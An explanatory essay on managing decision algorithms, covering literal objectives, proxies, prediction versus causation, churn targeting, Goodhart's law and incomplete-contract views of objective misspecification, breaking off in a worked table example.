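# Managing algorithmic decisions: literal objectives, unexplained outputs and goals that are hard to measure

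## What algorithms do in decisions and why they need managing

The algorithms that organisations use in decisions are computer procedures that turn data into a prediction, a ranking, a recommendation or an action. Lenders use them to score loan applications, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to skip a hearing, websites to choose which advertisement to show, and health departments to pick which kitchens to inspect. Managing an algorithm means deciding what it should predict, which data go into it, who acts on its output, and how to find out whether the decisions improved.

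Algorithms need managing because accurate prediction does not guarantee good decisions. Algorithms often predict better than experienced people, but an organisation that adopts an accurate one can still end up worse off, because the algorithm optimises only the quantity someone specified, gives no reasons for its output, and ignores goals that nobody measured. Michael Luca, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan made this argument to business readers in *Algorithms Need Managers, Too*, published in the Harvard Business Review in early 2016.

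### One decision, from data to action

Restaurant inspection is a convenient decision to follow from start to finish, because Luca helped run a project on it and the details are public. In *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) describe a contest they organised with the City of Boston, the review site Yelp and DrivenData, which hosts data-science competitions. Contestants had twelve weeks to write algorithms to predict where inspectors would find hygiene violations.

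The data consisted of 34,879 Boston inspection records going back to April 2006, together with Yelp reviews, ratings and business details for the city's restaurants. Each inspection record listed the number of minor, major and severe violations. Glaeser and colleagues combined the three counts into one score by weighting a minor violation 1, a major one 2 and a severe one 5. This score was the target (often called the label), which is the recorded outcome that a predictive algorithm learns to predict. A kitchen with one severe violation scores the same as one with five minor violations. People chose these weights, which the data did not determine, and other weights could have put the restaurants in a different order.

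Machine learning of this kind really involves two algorithms, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, point out. A training algorithm takes in a large set of past cases, each with its inputs and its known outcome, and produces a prediction algorithm. The prediction algorithm then takes the inputs of a new case, whose outcome nobody knows yet, and returns an estimate. The training step needs an exact statement of how bad each possible error is. This supplies the objective, the quantity that the procedure makes as large or as small as possible. In Boston the contestants had to make the following error small:

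$$\text{RMSLE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log(\hat{Y}_i+1)-\log(Y_i+1)\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of restaurants, $\hat{Y}_i$ the predicted violation score of restaurant $i$, and $Y_i$ the score that inspectors actually found. Because of the logarithms, the penalty depends on ratios. Predicting 1 where inspectors find 3 incurs the same penalty as predicting 15 where they find 31, so a two-point miss at a nearly clean kitchen counts as much as a sixteen-point miss at a filthy one. A health department might or might not want errors weighted this way, but using the formula means adopting this weighting, even if nobody at the department has thought about it.

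To turn the predictions into decisions, the city would rank its restaurants by predicted score and send inspectors to those at the top. Inspectors made 364 visits as usual during a six-week test period, and Glaeser and colleagues projected that the same number of visits would have found considerably more violations if inspectors had followed the winning algorithm's ranking. Here, the number of visits inspectors can make determines the cut-off. In other settings, someone has to choose it by judgement. An algorithm for bail hearings, for example, needs a level of risk above which it recommends detention, and Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the choice of that level as normative.

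The city ultimately cares about whether diners fall ill, but the inspection records do not measure that. The violation score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. It is a reasonable proxy, though it presumably also reflects what inspectors look for and how strictly they mark.

Other aims are missing from the data entirely. The 2016 article gives a first-hand account of work on a similar algorithm for a West Coast city. Officials liked the idea, but when the team asked for concerns, there was an awkward silence. One official then said that cramped neighbourhoods tended to have more violations, that these were also poorer neighbourhoods with more minority residents, and that she did not want the algorithm to target them excessively. This was a soft goal, meaning one that matters to the organisation but is unstated or hard to measure. The team addressed it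 by capping the number of inspections in each area.

The winning entry in Boston averaged the outputs of a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, two methods that each combine many decision trees (branching sequences of questions about the data). The system is a black box to an inspector, who can read the score but cannot trace how the reviews led to it.

### Why organisations use algorithms at all

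The case for using algorithms rests on a long research record, much of it older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared forecasts by clinicians, who weigh a case in their heads, with forecasts from a formula or a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces its main passages. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the statistical forecast did about as well as the clinician or better.

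In one of those studies, by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 University of Minnesota freshmen by entering their high-school rank and an aptitude score into a regression equation. Experienced counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers plus further aptitude tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. In the two groups that Sarbin tabulated, the clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and 0.70, and the counsellors' at 0.35 and 0.69. The differences between clerk and counsellors were not significant.

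Results were more mixed in Illinois, where Burgess scored 1,000 parole cases by simply counting how many of 21 factors were for or against the prisoner. Two prison psychiatrists did slightly better than his tally when they predicted success on parole (85 and 80 per cent correct, against 76). They did much worse when they predicted failure (30 and 51 per cent, against 69), even though they could set aside cases they found doubtful.

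Another study in the book suggests that people can pick out the relevant facts but go wrong when they combine them. Skilled case readers rated separate features of a client's initial interview, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the client's later progress with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

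Meehl was cautious about this result because he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were, some researchers had tested their equations on the same data they used to set the weights, and nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled a wider range of studies on human health and behaviour and found formal methods about 10% more accurate on average. Formal methods won by a substantial margin in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock also excerpts, Meehl put the share of studies in which clinicians did better at no more than 5%, so roughly half or more of the comparisons must have been close to a draw.

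Even when a formula is only as accurate as human judgment, it can be the better choice because it is cheaper and consistent. Sarbin's clerk did not have to interview anyone, and a formula always gives the same estimate for the same inputs. Judges vary much more. In research that Ludwig and Mullainathan summarise, the most lenient fifth of New York City judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth.

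Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, tried to put a money value on better prediction in public policy. They used a measure called the marginal value of public funds, which divides the benefit to the people whom a policy affects by its net cost to the government:

$$\text{MVPF}=\frac{\Delta W}{\Delta E-\Delta C}$$

$\Delta W$ is what those people would be willing to pay for the policy's effects, $\Delta E$ is the up-front spending, and $\Delta C$ is the spending the policy saves. When the savings exceed the up-front spending, the policy has no net cost to the government, and economists treat the ratio as infinite.

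All four of their cases come out infinite: deciding bail in New York, choosing workplaces for safety inspections, choosing emergency patients for heart-attack tests, and placing students in remedial or college-level courses. For bail, they assumed 1,000 fewer jail spells a year, a quarter of the reduction that an earlier simulation implied. At $34,500 saved per spell, that gives a $\Delta C$ of $34.5 million, compared with about $4 million to build and deploy the algorithm.

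They attribute these large returns partly to how poorly people rank cases. New York judges jailed about 10% of the defendants who posed close to zero risk, yet released nearly half of those in some groups whose predictable risk of failure was as high as 80%, so ranking defendants better could reduce both jailing and crime. Software can also be used repeatedly at little extra cost, unlike a social programme that loses its devoted staff as it grows.

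These figures should be treated with caution. Only the course-placement estimate comes from a randomised trial. The rest depend on simulations with past data and on assumptions about how far judges or doctors would follow the output. Ludwig and colleagues chose the examples themselves and included only carefully constructed algorithms, and their bail estimate is for a tool that Ludwig's research centre helped to build. They call for more development and testing, and say they are not arguing that governments should start scaling up such algorithms.

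Algorithms already in use also have a less flattering record. In American criminal justice, Ludwig and Mullainathan report, many deployed tools predicted no better than people or had no effect on outcomes, some produced racial disparities, and in some places decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years. They blame poor construction and expect careful builders to do better. A sceptic could reply that careful construction must be hard to find if so many public agencies bought badly built tools. Both views attribute the poor results to choices people made about the algorithm, and the 2016 article is about those choices.

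### The diagnosis of 2016 and its advice

In the experience of Luca and colleagues, problems often came from how people interact with an algorithm rather than from a bug. People treat it like an employee or a colleague and expect it to fill in what they left unsaid. But algorithms are, in their words, "extremely literal". They pursue the stated objective and give no weight to anything left out of it.

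Their main illustration is click-bait. Social media sites wanted to offer content that users would find appealing and engaging. An algorithm needs something it can count, so the sites chose clicks, a fair proxy given that people usually click on what interests them. Selection by clicks alone then filled the sites with superficial and offensive material, which hurt their reputation. A human editor with the same instruction would have understood it as "Maximize quality as measured by clicks". The algorithm maximised clicks. An editor brings to the job a great many aims that nobody has to write down, while an aim missing from an algorithm's objective has a weight of exactly zero. (Whether the description also fits language-model agents, which take their instructions in ordinary words, is a separate question.)

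Luca and colleagues add that algorithms are black boxes. An algorithm may identify the employees who are most likely to succeed without showing which attributes matter, or the newspaper article that readers are most likely to share without showing why. The article's summary box applies this claim to all algorithms, which goes too far. Anyone could see how much each of the two inputs contributed to the clerk's forecast in Minnesota, and the New York bail tool displays its calculation as a weighted average of factors so that users can interpret it. Literalness is harder to avoid, because even a fully transparent equation for first-quarter grades predicts only those grades.

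Luca and colleagues first advise managers to state all their goals, including soft ones, define them, and quantify how much each one matters. They recommend asking everyone for their concerns and letting them speak candidly, because people tend to express soft goals as concerns. The designer can then include several weighted outcomes in the objective. If a goal is hard to measure, managers should keep it in mind when they act on the results. As a warning, Luca and colleagues cite the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for typically African American names brought up advertisements for arrest records. They attribute this to the objective of maximising clicks, because people searching for those names clicked on such advertisements more, which made the advertisements appear even more often.

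Managers should also minimise myopia, the tendency to favour outcomes that can be measured soon over those that arrive later. A consumer-goods company used sales forecasts to choose which products to buy in China and sell in the United States. The products sold well for several months, but then customers started returning them. The company cared about quality but had forecast only sales. It then also forecast how much customers would enjoy and keep a product, and returns fell sharply.

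Luca and colleagues recommend using wide and diverse data. In a table with one row per customer, extra rows improve predictions, but they think extra columns, which record more about each customer, are more powerful. Text is wide in this sense because every word is a clue. They also recommend fairly unrelated sources, since a data set that repeats what another contains adds little.

An algorithm that predicts well in one setting may do worse in another. Netflix held a million-dollar contest for an algorithm that could predict which films a customer would like, and the winning algorithm worked for DVDs by post but much less well once customers moved to streaming. An algorithm built on Boston's violations might likewise do worse in Orlando, where the weather is hotter and the food-safety problems differ. A prediction also doesn't necessarily show which action would help. If short tweets get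 more retweets, shortening a tweet might not help, because other features that tend to accompany short tweets may be responsible.

Luca and colleagues support all this with cases, some from their own work for companies and cities and others from well-known public episodes. They do not compare organisations that followed the advice with organisations that did not, or estimate how often literal objectives do harm. Outsiders cannot check the cases of the consumer-goods company and the West Coast city, because the article names neither. The article does describe a large randomised experiment in which eBay advertised to some people and not to others and found the advertisements mostly useless, but the experiment tested advertising, not a way of managing algorithms. The article also reports that Boston found its usual number of violations with 40% fewer inspectors, as if this had already happened,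 but Glaeser and colleagues, Luca among them, give the 40% as a projection. The paper by Glaeser and colleagues repeats that algorithms are "extremely literal" but refers readers to the 2016 article for more, so it adds no independent support for the claim.

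## Checking whether a prediction can settle the decision

A manager's first check is whether the decision needs a forecast or knowledge of what an action would change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference with two decisions about rain. One person faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. He needs only the chance of rain, because his umbrella does not affect the weather.

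They write the payoff from a decision as $\pi(X_0,Y)$, where $X_0$ is the action and $Y$ the outcome. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The first term is the action's direct value at a given outcome. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so calculating this term requires a prediction of $Y$. The second term is the action's effect on the outcome multiplied by the value of that change. It is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather. For the rain dance, the first term is zero because dancing has no value here apart from any rain it brings. That decision depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain, which a weather forecast doesn't estimate.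 When both terms matter, the decision requires an estimate of the action's effect as well as a forecast.

Good forecasting can even make an algorithm a worse guide to causes. Suppose a regression gives one variable a coefficient of 1, plus or minus 0.001, and another a coefficient of 4, plus or minus 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so a forecaster does better to shrink it towards zero, even though this biases it. Machine-learning methods do this systematically. They choose the function $f$ that minimises

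$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-f(x_i)\right)^2+\lambda R(f)$$

where $R(f)$ penalises functions that would vary a lot from one sample to the next, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Analysts pick $\lambda$ by holding back part of the data and seeing which value predicts it best. The procedure rewards accurate values of $y$, and without further assumptions the weights inside $f$ do not measure the effect of anything. (Explanation methods that report which inputs mattered have the same limit.)

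### Joint replacement as a prediction problem

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and the painful recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards goes through the pain without benefiting. Surgeons already know that the operation helps people who live long enough, but they lack a forecast of which patients will.

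Of 98,090 patients who had a joint replaced in 2010, 1.4% died within a month and another 4.2% died in the following eleven months. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted only the later deaths, because the surgery itself may have caused the early ones, and including those would have reintroduced the causal term. They fitted a lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, to 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the remaining 32,695.

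Among the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in the eleven-month window, as did 24.2% of the riskiest 10%. (The paper's text gives 56% for the top 1%, but the 43.5% in its table fits better with its statement that this group accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.) Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients of median risk who had not had one. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation averted. Restricting the change to the riskiest 1% would avert 1,984 futile operations, but more than half of even that group survived the year.

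### Knowing the payoffs

A forecast cannot determine how many postponed operations are worth accepting to avoid one futile operation. That requires what the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call judgment, which means knowing the payoffs of each action in each situation. They distinguish it from prediction. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella takes both. If carrying it is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 5, it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. For someone in an expensive suit, who rates a soaking at 20, the threshold falls to 5%. If an accurate forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, the first person is right to leave the umbrella at home and the second is right to take it. The payoff function is an input to the formula above, so somebody has to exercise judgment before the calculation starts.

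Sometimes a decision can improve even though nobody can state the payoffs exactly. A study of antibiotic prescribing, *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, expresses the gain from replacing doctors' choices with an algorithm-supported rule as

$$\Pi=\alpha\sum_i y_i(\delta_i-d_i)-\beta\sum_i(\delta_i-d_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ has a bacterial infection, $d_i$ is 1 if the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the rule would prescribe one. The value of treating a bacterial infection is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the cost of each prescription. Policymakers do not generally know either number, so the study considers rules that treat as many bacterial infections as the doctors did while using as few antibiotics as possible. Suppose doctors write 100 prescriptions, of which 60 go to patients with bacterial infections, and a rule would treat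 60 such patients with 90 prescriptions. The first sum is then zero and the gain is $10\beta$, which is positive whatever $\alpha$ is. But if a health service would accept a few more untreated infections in return for a large fall in antibiotic use, it has to assign values to $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

People's choices are not always a good record of what they want, so an algorithm that learns the payoffs from those choices can get them wrong. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what a household eats and restocks accordingly. Someone who finishes the crisps whenever there are any in the house, but wishes there were none, would get more crisps, even though the pantry had predicted their behaviour correctly.

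### Accurate forecasts, useless actions

The short tweets that Luca and colleagues discuss present a rain-dance problem, because the writer gains from shortening a tweet only if that causes more people to retweet it. An algorithm can predict retweets accurately without estimating that effect.

In *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions*, Klotz interviews the economist Susan Athey, who gives the example of a hotel owner whose past data show that rooms sell best when prices are high. A forecaster could use this pattern to predict a full house, but it arises because hotels charge more in busy periods. An owner who raised prices in a quiet week to fill the rooms would be disappointed. Athey adds that more data of the same kind would not help. The owner needs to see what happens when prices differ for similar rooms at similar times, which usually takes an experiment.

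eBay ran experiments of this kind on its search advertising. People who clicked on its paid search advertisements bought a lot, which made the advertisements look very profitable, but people who click are often about to buy anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, separated the two explanations with a series of large field experiments that switched paid advertisements off for part of the company's traffic and compared sales. The true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. Advertisements on brand keywords, which appear when someone searches for eBay by name, had no measurable short-term benefit. On other keywords the advertisements did influence new and infrequent buyers. Most of the money, however, went on frequent buyers whom they did not influence, so the average return was negative.

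Because the effect differed so much between buyers, eBay had reason to ask whom to advertise to as well as whether to advertise. Call centres face the same question when they buy software that identifies which customers to ring. According to Athey, such systems typically predict who will buy if called, and many of those people would have bought without a call. Customers who would buy only if called may be less likely to buy overall, so they rank lower. She does think the forecast is useful if it can identify people who will never buy whatever the company does, because the company can then stop calling them.

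### Predicting who will respond

Subscription businesses have long used a similar shortcut to keep customers. They rank customers by their risk of leaving, or churn, and contact those at the top. An experiment that Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher published in 2016 gave an early warning about this practice. In it, a telecoms company recommended new price plans to its customers. Two months after the campaign, 10% of the contacted customers had left, compared with 6% of a control group that was not contacted, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine.

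In Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, Ascarza explains that the message made some customers notice how much they were spending and may have prompted others to look at what competitors offered. Losses were highest among customers whose usage varied a lot or was falling, and among those who often exceeded their allowance. Customers with steady, growing usage left much less often.

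Ascarza then proposed a different ranking in *Retention Futility* (2018). For a customer with characteristics $x$, the useful quantity is the reduction in the chance of leaving that the offer brings about:

$$\tau(x)=P(\text{leaves}\mid \text{no offer},x)-P(\text{leaves}\mid \text{offer},x)$$

Suppose an offer would lower one customer's probability of leaving from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10%. A churn model ranks the first customer higher, even though the offer would achieve almost nothing for that customer, whereas ranking by $\tau$ puts the second customer first.

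A company cannot calculate $\tau$ from its ordinary records, because each customer either received the offer or did not. Ascarza's method starts with a pilot in which the company takes a sample of customers and sends the offer to a randomly chosen part of it. A random forest then estimates how the offer's effect varies with customers' past behaviour and demographic details. The company uses these estimates to choose which of its remaining customers should receive the offer.

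The data came from a North American membership organisation that added a gift to its renewal letter and a Middle Eastern mobile operator that offered extra credit by text message. Ascarza found little correlation between a customer's risk of leaving and responsiveness to the offer. Targeting by responsiveness instead of risk lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, as the American Marketing Association reports in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, and in some cases targeting the riskiest customers increased churn. An earlier award notice from the American Marketing Association (2019) describes the comparison as modelled from the field data, so neither company had run the two ways of targeting side by side. Because the offers were assigned at random, the simulation still had a much firmer basis than ordinary customer records would have given it.

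*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* later tested this idea in two field experiments. Its method ranks customers by how much an offer would add to profit, after its cost, and penalises errors more heavily for customers with more profit at stake. It produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models. Algorithms can therefore help with causal decisions, provided they learn from data in which someone has varied the action at random.

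### The objection to predicting people's futures

If most important decisions depend on what an action changes, Kleinberg and colleagues may have overestimated how often a forecast is enough. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They criticize systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that individual based on the prediction. These systems include bail scores, hiring scores and the screening of families for child neglect, but not Boston's ranking of restaurants. They consider such systems illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

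Wang and colleagues drew on 387 reports, articles and web pages to list 47 possible examples of systems that base decisions on predictions, then studied eight consequential ones that were still in use. They checked each against seven objections: the gap between prediction and intervention, proxies that miss what matters, training data that differ from the cases at hand, the poor predictability of social outcomes, unequal performance between groups, the cost of providing proper appeals, and gaming by the people being scored. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system, and they argue that the systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

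They point out that tutoring would do little good for a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. Decisions can also change the outcome that the algorithm predicts, as when a high risk score leads to a high bail amount, which makes reoffending more likely. Existing treatment can mislead an algorithm too. One that predicted hospital readmission rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment reduced the danger. A hospital that gave these patients less care because of their low scores would have put them at risk.

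Accuracy checks may miss harm caused by acting on a prediction. Suppose a hospital withholds a demanding treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly. They do badly, partly because they weren't treated, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows formally that this can happen, though in a deliberately simple setting. It recommends judging such models by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes.

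The evidence for the wider claim that these systems usually fail is less complete. For more than half of the 56 pairings of system and objection, Wang and colleagues have only partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a shortage of research. They show that the same problems recur, but they do not measure how much harm each problem causes or whether the judges, recruiters and caseworkers who would otherwise decide do better. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

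Wang and colleagues also criticise the joint-replacement example. Patients differ in how much they gain from surgery and in how they feel about risk, and the forecast of death includes neither. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this point by checking whether the riskiest patients seemed to need the operation more. They used visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring about average need, but it is little guide to whether an individual patient would gladly take the risk. Wang and colleagues direct their full criticism at a system that would decide all such surgery, and say their objection is weaker if the algorithm only reallocates the operations of the riskiest 1%.

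The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wang and colleagues report that they have found no problem in which one can identify the *best* intervention without causal modelling. Kleinberg and colleagues are concerned only with whether to take one particular action whose effect is already clear. Doctors do face such decisions. They know that antibiotics do not cure viral infections, so predicting which infections are bacterial is directly useful. They also know that a knee replacement does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards, so predicting which patients will die soon is useful too.

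A bail decision depends partly on prediction and partly on what each option would cause. A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing, so a good forecast of who would skip one helps a judge choose between jail and release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues caution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that the forecast's value depends on a clear link between prediction and decision and on specifying which outcomes count. Courts can also remind defendants of their court dates, which reduced missed hearings in research cited by Wang and colleagues. A risk score would not have shown that reminders work, because learning that required sending them to some defendants and comparing those defendants with others.

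## Writing the objective for a system that takes it literally

Once a forecast or ranking looks useful, someone has to write down what the algorithm should maximise. The objective is often a weighted sum:

$$w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_Ls_L$$

Each $s_i$ measures something the organisation wants, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much one unit of it counts. The ratio of two weights sets the rate at which the algorithm trades one measure for the other. Suppose a news site gives a click a weight of 1 and a reader who returns next month a weight of 20. An algorithm that maximises the sum will lose a returning reader to gain 21 clicks, but not to gain 19. If the site cuts the second weight to 2, three clicks are enough. If it leaves returning readers out, their weight is zero, and the algorithm will lose any number of them to gain a single click.

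Leaving a goal out of the objective does harm only when that goal competes with the stated ones for the same budget, screen space or working hours. The algorithm can then do better on the stated goals by shifting resources away from the unstated one.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Organisations had this problem with employees long before they had it with software. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an article about systems that reward one behaviour while managers hope for another. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), describes the health-claims division of a large American insurance company. The company wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers usually complained only when they received too little. Staff often couldn't tell from a doctor's statement which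 of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have hurt their record on a separate standard for paying claims within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The same division withheld the whole annual pay rise, normally 4 or 5 per cent, from anyone with three or more absences or late arrivals in six months. Each absence counted once, whether it lasted two days or ten. An employee on a second absence who feared a third could therefore stay at home until the first was more than six months old. The company's rules gave no weight to overpayments or to the length of an absence.

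Kerr blames such systems partly on managers' fondness for simple, countable standards and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. His evidence is a collection of examples, some of which are weaker than they seem. Broward County in Florida paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Without figures from a county that paid the same fee either way, it's impossible to tell how many of those findings resulted from the higher fee.

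Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system that looks inconsistent can be sensible. That defence relies on employees who will pursue the second goal unrewarded. Kerr accepts that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing their job well whatever the pay scheme, but he calls their employer a "fortunate bystander". A later chapter, *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), argues that much research on management control has come to treat measurement and pay as sufficient, and has neglected the other ways companies influence behaviour. Most of those other ways have no counterpart in a ranking algorithm, which has no professional pride or loyalty to make up for a badly chosen measure.

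### Why a good measure can stop working

Kerr's examples show people neglecting what a measure omits. A measure can also track a goal well for years and then stop doing so once people use it as a target. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account in his own voice reposted by a central-banking blog, traces it to monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the targeted measures seemed to have broken down the most. At a conference that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on limited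 evidence.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine relationships, rather than coincidences, that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were gathered. Setting a new target changes those conditions.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest, which they call regressional, affects every imperfect measure. If a measure $M$ equals the true goal $G$ plus random noise, then choosing the cases with the highest $M$ also favors cases where the noise happens to be high. Suppose $G$ and the noise follow independent normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread. A case with an $M$ of 4 then has a $G$ of only 2 on average. Choosing high scorers still makes sense, but their $G$ will tend to be lower than their scores suggest.

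In the extremal version, selection pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, instruments may under-record wind speeds above their design limit, so a rule that links recorded wind to damage fails in the worst storms. In the causal version, the intervention alters the relationship. Somebody who uses a wind-speed model to place windmills may build so many that they change the wind. The adversarial version involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

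Click-bait probably involves two of these mechanisms. Ranking by clicks moves a site towards headlines unlike those for which clicks used to indicate interest (extremal), and publishers then write more such headlines because they bring in money (adversarial). Knowing the mechanism helps a manager choose the right remedy. A less noisy measure, for instance, reduces the regressional error but does not stop publishers from changing their headlines. Manheim and Garrabrant offer simple models of each mechanism but no data on how common it is.

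### Contracts with gaps

People carry out incomplete instructions all the time, usually without disaster. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics and law of contracts to explain how. Even an agreement as specific as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves some terms unstated. Neither party expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or a payment if the peas are rotten.

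Contracts have gaps because the people drafting them can't foresee everything, thinking through every case takes too much effort, and a court could not verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel to each reason in the design of objectives. The designer may overlook a side effect, run out of time, want something that no known technique can make a system learn, or plan to revise the objective after seeing how it works. They conclude that wrongly specified objectives are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

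They show what people add to a contract with a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. The robot learned its route when the room was empty, and now a vase stands in the way. Since breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward, the robot goes straight through it. A person would walk round the vase, even if her contract paid per box and never mentioned vases. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she might feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations of this kind implied terms. Courts and custom supply them, and both parties know this when they make the agreement.

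Kerr's insurance staff had the same access to law and custom as the woman carrying boxes, yet they overpaid claims because the customers were content and the company wasn't tracking overpayments. Shared norms seem to fill gaps in an objective best when a breach is visible and someone will object to it. Replacing an algorithm with a person therefore may not fill every gap.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require systems that can consult norms from outside their objective. They don't think designers could give a system a fixed list of values instead, because the right answer depends too much on circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. A general instruction to disturb the surroundings as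 little as possible would get some of these cases wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's other suggestion is easier to apply to an ordinary business algorithm. When a contract can't cover everything, economists sometimes recommend selling the business to the person who runs it, since an owner bears all the consequences of a decision. Similarly, an algorithm's objective can include the wider results of its work. The objective for a system that tags photographs on a social network could also reward the size of the network, advertising revenue and staff retention, and penalize bad publicity. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think probably worsened all of these measures. But such measures change slowly and for many reasons, so the effect of any one tag would be very hard to detect.

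### When a missing goal makes optimisation harmful

Incomplete objectives are common, but many do more good than harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to find out when the harm is greater.

The model describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$. The designer wants more of each, so the true value $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, $C(s)\le 0$, limits which combinations are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The designer can specify only $J$ of the attributes, where $J<L$, and gives the algorithm a proxy objective $\tilde U$ that rises with each of those and does not depend on the rest. The algorithm then changes the world step by step, within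 the constraint, to make $\tilde U$ as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The system's true value is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

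Suppose, for illustration, that the site starts with scores of 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. No score can fall below zero, and the two left out of the objective fall at the same pace.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Sum of squares | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
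| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
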